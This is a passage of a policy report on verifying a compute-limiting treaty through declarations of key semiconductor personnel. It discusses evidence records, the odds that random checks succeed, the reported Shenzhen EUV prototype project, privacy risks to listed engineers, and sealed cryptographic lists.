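| Record | Omission it can expose | How a state could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll and badge logs at a declared fab | Someone who works there but is not on the list, or a listed engineer who draws her pay but never comes in | Have a colleague swipe her badge, edit the log, or pay staff through another company |
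| Tool makers' service logs | A scanner at an undeclared address, or a fab engineer who deals with the tool maker but is not on the list | Maintain the machine without the tool maker, or buy one second-hand |
| Patents and papers | A supposedly retired specialist who is still developing chipmaking technology | Stop publishing, or leave her name off |
| Professional profiles and job advertisements | A former holder with a different employer from the declared one, or a company hiring for duties that no declared site performs | Delete the profile, leave an old one online, or recruit through a front company |
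| Departures from declared fabs | Several people who left for no clear reason, or for an employer that cannot produce them | Invent employers, or lend the engineers instead of letting them leave |

Badge logs are the most useful of these against loans. Scher notes that companies already use them to check that employees aren't secretly working second jobs. A government that controls the fab can edit the log, but the edited log still has to match the fab's other records. If a patterning engineer's badge opens the cleanroom door every weekday from February to November but she doesn't approve a single exposure setting in that time, inspectors should ask to meet her.

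Scher also suggests that AI developers could keep a cryptographically signed ledger of their code for later audits. A fab could similarly protect its logs by sending the technical body a digital fingerprint of each day's entries, a short string of characters that anyone can recompute from the entries but nobody can turn back into them. If someone later edited the log, the fingerprint would no longer match. To deceive inspectors, the state would have to fake every day's log on the day itself, before it knew which days they would ask about.

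Service logs cover only machines that the tool maker still maintains. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) found that auctions in China were selling older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. Its sources said intermediary companies sometimes hide who is buying the parts. The treaty should therefore require sellers to report the serial number and buyer of every used scanner. If a scanner's service history stops at an auction, the verifier can then ask the buyer where the scanner is.

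Patents can reveal a specialist's new work even when nobody declares it. Reuters used patent filings to trace Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, to a research institute in Shanghai, where his team had filed eight patents on extreme-ultraviolet light sources in 18 months. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reviews scientific literature systematically for its nuclear safeguards, according to Scher. Searching patents and papers would work less well for fab engineers, who publish little because their employers keep manufacturing processes secret.

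Job advertisements and company registers can also reveal links between organisations that appear separate. A news report carried by Euronext about Chinese-made immersion scanners used corporate and recruitment records to show that the firms Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address in Shanghai. A shared address proves little by itself, but it would be a good reason to compare the firms' staff lists.

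When departures are unexplained, Scher suggests using financial intelligence to detect hiring. According to Reuters, a Chinese recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Fifty such bonuses would cost at least $21 million. Foreign agencies might notice payments to people who still live abroad, but would find it much harder to follow money that never leaves China.

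### How much a random check achieves

A verifier could not compare all these records for every person on the list, so it would have to choose. Suppose a secret project takes k listed people, the verifier checks a random share p of the list, and a check on a participant exposes her with probability d. If the checks are independent, then:

chance of at least one exposure = 1 − (1 − pd)^k

| Listed people in the project | 5% checked, checks never fail | 5% checked, each check works 20% of the time | 20% checked, each check works 20% of the time |
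|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | about 40% | 87% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 34% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No number of these checks will detect a project that hires only unlisted people. For any other project, the result depends only on the product of p and d, so doubling the quality of each check is worth as much as doubling the number of people checked. Improving the checks is usually preferable to checking more people, because each additional check intrudes on someone who has probably done nothing wrong.

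With 50 participants, 5% of the list checked each year and a 20% success rate, the formula gives a 40% chance of at least one exposure in one year and 78% over three. Repeating the checks helps less than that, because a cover story that survives one check will probably survive the same check again. Inspectors should therefore vary their methods, perhaps comparing badge logs one year and asking to meet people the next.

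The verifier can do better by concentrating its checks on people who are more likely to be involved. Suppose a state's list has 2,000 names, including 200 people who have recently left a covered fab, and the verifier can check 100 people. If it spends half its checks on the leavers and the state recruited all 50 participants from that group, the chance of exposure rises from 40% to 92%. If the state borrowed all 50 from the other 1,800, the chance falls from 40% to 24%. The verifier should keep the split secret and change it from year to year.

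Most failed checks would have innocent explanations, such as sick leave or a clerical error. If 3% of honest people failed, 100 random checks a year would produce about three false alarms. If 50 of the 2,000 people named were participants, and checking a participant had a 20% chance of exposing them, the same checks would expose one participant every two years on average. The verifier should respond to a failed check by asking for a second record or a meeting, and make an accusation only if the explanation turns out not to be credible.

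### The engineers in Shenzhen

Reuters' report offers a real case on which to test these methods. Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, finishing it in early 2025. The machine generates extreme-ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip when the report was published. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

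One recruit, a veteran ASML engineer, received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. The project told its staff that nobody outside could know what they were building, or even that they were there.

The account relies on anonymous sources, and neither the Chinese authorities nor Huawei, which reportedly coordinates the wider effort, responded to Reuters. But a second person independently confirmed the false identity cards. ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* reports that South Korean specialists think China may publicise prototypes partly to persuade the United States to relax its export controls. That is a good reason to doubt that the machine will soon be useful, but a weaker reason to doubt the aliases, since the project was trying to keep them secret.

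The laboratory is not a fab, and no compute treaty was in force. But lithography machines are among the "key inputs" in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, so a treaty would probably need to detect a project like this. The rules proposed so far would have done badly:

| Declaration rule | Whom it would have covered in Shenzhen |
|---|---|
| Names of people who perform listed duties at or for covered fabs | Probably nobody, because the laboratory makes no chips |
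| Names of people who service scanners anywhere | Anyone who dismantles or recalibrates a complete scanner, but China would have had to report them |
| Names of people who have left scanner-service jobs at a tool maker | Former ASML service engineers, but not people who had only designed machines |
| Movement entries for people who leave covered roles | The same former service engineers, with a new employer only if they or China reported it honestly |
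| Headcounts from legacy fabs | Nobody |

The annex needs a fifth duty to cover the designers:

*Scanner development: designing, building, copying or testing the light source, optics or wafer table of an immersion or extreme-ultraviolet scanner, wherever the work takes place.*

As with scanner service, the tool maker's state should also report people who have left such jobs, including retirees. Reuters' sources describe recently retired, Chinese-born engineers as prime targets for recruiters because they still have the knowledge but face fewer professional constraints. ASML told Reuters that only select employees can access its extreme-ultraviolet know-how. If ASML keeps a record of who has that access, it could compile this part of the list from it.

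Under this rule, the Netherlands might report that an engineer had retired in 2021 and moved to China, and China would then have to declare what she was doing now. An alias would hide her inside the laboratory, but China would still have to account for her under her real name. It could say that she was retired and have her appear for an afternoon to confirm it, so a check would often fail.

Reuters doesn't say how many former ASML employees joined. If 30 of them were on the Dutch list, and the verifier checked a tenth of the list with a 20% chance of exposing each recruit it checked, it would have a 45% chance of exposing at least one. It would have no chance using the covered-fab list alone.

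A list could also make a defector more useful. The recruit who recognised his colleagues could have given the verifier several real names to check at once. If each entry included a sealed photograph, even a defector who knew only the aliases could have picked people out. Photographs would also help because a search of border records by passport number might miss some recruits. Reuters' sources said that some who had become citizens of other countries received Chinese passports.

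No rule about former employees would have covered the roughly 100 recent graduates who take apart and reassemble lithography components at the site. Other projects may not need a toolmaker's former employees. Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, says its extreme-ultraviolet light source produces more than 15 watts, according to ANI. A commercial machine needs roughly 500 watts. The start-up's founders may never have worked for ASML. The scanner-development duty would require China to report them, but a foreign employer might have no record to check the report against.

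### How a list could harm the people on it

A list of names would tell recruiters who does the most important work at each fab. Companies already take risks to get this information. Taiwan's Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau was investigating 17 companies accused of illegally recruiting technical staff there, according to DIGITIMES's *From free flow to tight control* (2026). In the Netherlands, two Chinese employees of ASML told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. Intelligence services could use a list in the same way, or search it for people who are in debt or have relatives the services could threaten.

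The engineers' own governments might be a greater danger. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that China now requires certain AI specialists at Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before they travel abroad. According to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, which relays the story, the authorities chose people by the importance of their work, not by seniority alone. A key-personnel declaration would list chip engineers on much the same basis. DIGITIMES also reports that China is preparing to tighten exit controls on key technical workers. The government could compile such a list without a treaty, but the treaty would require it to keep one and give it an excuse to do so.

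Democracies could misuse a list too. The Dutch Ministry of Defence told Reuters it is developing policies under which research institutions would screen staff, partly to keep sensitive technology from people "who are at risk of being pressured". An engineer with family in China might lose access to her work because a declaration drew attention to her skills. Scher warns more generally that governments could use verification for political repression and excessive surveillance.

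Listed engineers may also find it harder to change jobs, since the paperwork could deter employers and a foreign government might refuse them visas. These burdens would fall on people who never chose work related to arms control.

Privacy law could prevent some of the reporting. Reuters notes that European privacy laws limit ASML's ability to track former employees, and the rule for retired scanner developers requires such tracking. Each state would probably need to pass a law authorising the declaration. That law should specify what the state collects, who may see it and when the state must delete it. Lawyers in each country should check the draft before negotiators settle on a form of declaration, because a list of names might be lawful in one country but not in another.

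### What the verifier needs to know

Harack and colleagues describe these problems as a tradeoff between transparency and security. A state must reveal enough to show it is complying, but whatever else it reveals could help an adversary. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors because he feared they would learn about the security apparatus that protected him. So a state might file a short list, as Iraq did in 2002, even if it had no weapons to hide.

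The tradeoff is less severe when a check reveals only whether a state is complying, or when a rival already has the information. Many chip engineers describe their jobs on public profiles, so an intelligence service might learn little from a declaration of their names. An engineer's exact duty and current site are more sensitive. Harack and colleagues think even the location of an important person's workplace could be a security concern.

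They also consider using AI systems to monitor key personnel continuously, but doubt that states could ever make it acceptable. The monitoring system would be a very valuable target for hackers. Occasional checks on a list avoid most of this danger because the verifier never collects a full record of anyone's movements.

Random selection also protects the people being checked. If inspectors interviewed only suspects, a government would learn from every interview whom the verifier suspected, and perhaps that someone had informed on that person. When most interviews are random, an engineer can truthfully say that anyone might have been picked. The verifier should therefore mix the names it has reason to ask about with randomly chosen ones.

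### Sealed lists and coded identities

The best safeguard is to keep most of the names sealed. Harack and colleagues describe cryptographic escrow, which resembles the encrypted list that Fetter suggested for warheads. For a name list, it would work as follows:

1. The state writes an entry for each person and adds a long random number to it. Without that number, a rival could compute fingerprints for every engineer it knew and look for matches.
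2. It computes a digital fingerprint of each entry and gives the fingerprints to the technical body, which then knows how many people are on the list but not who they are.
3. When the technical body asks for entry 812, the state hands over the entry and its random number.
4. The technical body recomputes the fingerprint. If it doesn't match, the state has changed the entry since it filed the list.

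Harack and colleagues warn that a state could put lies in an escrow that nobody ever opens. The verifier should therefore open some entries at random every year, in addition to any it opens for cause. At 5% a year, an entry would have a 40% chance of being opened at random within ten years. States could also agree to start with a long delay before each opening and shorten it as they came to trust the system.

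Grounds for opening an entry could include a sighting at an undeclared site, a conflict between two states' reports or a specific claim by a whistleblower. Someone other than the two rivals should decide whether the evidence is good enough. For searches of property, Scher suggests an international judge appointed with the host country's consent, and the same judge could rule on entries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that several parties approve any enforcement action, because verification could concentrate power. Requiring several approvals would be too slow for routine openings but reasonable before anyone publishes a name.

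The main drawback of a sealed list is that the verifier cannot search it. If an intelligence service sees Maria Lindqvist at an unmarked industrial park, the verifier has to ask the state whether she is on the list, which reveals its interest in her. The state could falsely say no, but her entry would still be in the escrow, and a random opening could later expose the lie. If negotiators found this safeguard too weak, they could have a neutral custodian hold a searchable copy, though that would give hackers a single place to attack.

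Coded identities would let the verifier follow people's careers without knowing their names. The declaration would show, for example, that person L-4471 had moved from patterning at Fab 2 to yield analysis at Fab 5. Her code would have to stay the same when she changed employers, and the sealed entry would link it to her name. Otherwise, a state could give a new graduate the code of an engineer it had sent to a secret fab. Codes protect people poorly at small sites. If only one engineer at a fab transfers processes to other production lines, anyone who knows the industry could work out who she is.

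A sealed list of coded entries would suit the first years of a treaty better than open names. It would also be safer under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. That agreement passes declarations unfiltered to American and Chinese verification teams, but with a sealed list those teams would at first receive only codes and fingerprints.

### Consent, pay and retraining

Listing only people who consent would leave a large gap in the declaration, though it sounds like the fairest method. If a tenth of 2,000 engineers refused, 200 people would be missing, and a state could hide a crew of 50 among them. An engineer might also find it hard to refuse if her employer wanted her to agree, or to agree if her government wanted her to refuse. A state should tell people when it lists them, show them their entries and let them correct mistakes. Consent makes more sense for extras that the verifier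 can do without, such as a recorded interview.

An allowance would compensate listed people for the inconvenience, but it wouldn't stop many from accepting a better offer. Paying $10,000 a year to each of the 13,500 current holders in the middle estimate would cost $135 million a year, and an engineer would need 42 years of payments to match the smallest signing bonus Reuters found. The treaty should also prohibit anyone who receives the list from using it to recruit, and the technical body should record who opens each entry so it can investigate leaks.

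Money might achieve more if the treaty directed it to people who have just retired or lost their jobs. A tool maker could pay retired engineers to train apprentices for a few weeks a year, which would give the engineers a reason to stay in touch and the verifier an easy way to confirm where they were. Retraining could help engineers who lost work because the treaty reduced chip production. They would stay on the list until their look-back period ended, even if they had moved to another industry, such as making solar panels.
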